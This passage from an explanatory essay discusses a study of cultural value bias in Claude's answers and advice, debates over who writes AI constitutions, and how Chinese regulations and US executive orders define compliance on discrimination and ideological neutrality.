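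Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. This makes Claude look more extreme than it is, because it compares Claude's single answers with national averages. In a country that averages 9.0 out of 10, many people probably answered 10, and their answers would also fall outside the range of national averages.

Pourdavood then turned the questions into requests for advice and added the sentence "I'm writing to you from" one of 12 countries. In one request, a parent asks what to do after a son comes out as gay. A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 rated the position that each answer implied. In the 545 cases with survey data for the country, naming it moved the rating towards the national average 15% of the time, moved it away 10% of the time, and left it unchanged 75% of the time. Pourdavood also reports average shifts close to zero, but these are less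 informative because a rise on one question can cancel a fall on another. Across all the advice, Claude left the matter to the user's own culture or values only 3.5% of the time.

Claude's advice was almost uniformly neutral, even though its values were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries. People who believe that everyone deserves the same moral advice will see this as a strength. But following the same advice may carry legal or family risks in Bangladesh that it wouldn't in Sweden.

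The study can't show that the constitution caused these results. Pourdavood had no version of Claude trained without a constitution for comparison, and acknowledges that training text and human feedback may have contributed. Removing the system prompt barely changed the answers, but it doesn't undo the training. Models from many developers lean the same way, so the lean can arise without a constitution. Claude Sonnet 4 is also older than the constitution Anthropic published in 2026.

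Who writes a model's constitution remains a concern even if the constitution had little effect in this case, because principles written within one culture are unlikely to correct that culture's assumptions. Public input helps only if it comes from a broad enough group. In an earlier experiment that Pourdavood describes, about 1,000 people contributed to a model's constitution, all of them Americans.

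*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help write and repeatedly revise the constitution of a national model. It warns that a constitution has to change with society, but can't serve its purpose if it changes too easily. Anthropic's 2026 constitution handles change by relying more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that judgement should in principle cope better with new circumstances, while rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and evaluate. Relying more on judgement could also give more influence to the values the model learned from its training text.

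### What governments count as compliance

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, require companies to take effective steps against discrimination by country, region and occupation, among other characteristics. The same article requires services to uphold core socialist values and forbids content that damages the nation's image. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turned these duties into tests from November 2025. Its list of 31 risks includes discrimination by country, region and occupation, and at least 90% of a service's sampled answers must pass.

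Compliance in China therefore means avoiding discriminatory content while protecting China's reputation. A model could comply if it treated all foreign countries alike but favoured China. The ban on occupational discrimination would cover contempt for couriers or cleaners, but probably not a preference for technology shares.

President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites altered images of historical figures, as in the Gemini episode, as one reason. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. Under December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, companies show compliance largely by providing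 documentation and a way for users to report problems.

The order mostly requires developers to aim for neutrality and be transparent. A model that leans Western because of its training text could comply, since nobody intended the lean. The order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid, so supporters of those policies can reasonably argue that its definition of neutrality is not neutral.

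Another order, from December 2025, told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that make companies alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The commission's proposed policy statement followed in July 2026. On this reasoning, a company complies by giving accurate answers, and it could be deceiving its customers if it changed correct ones to make results more equal between groups. Accuracy is a workable standard for questions about Nigeria's population or Brazil's murder rate, but it offers no guidance on whether to accept an arranged marriage, because that question has no single truthful answer.
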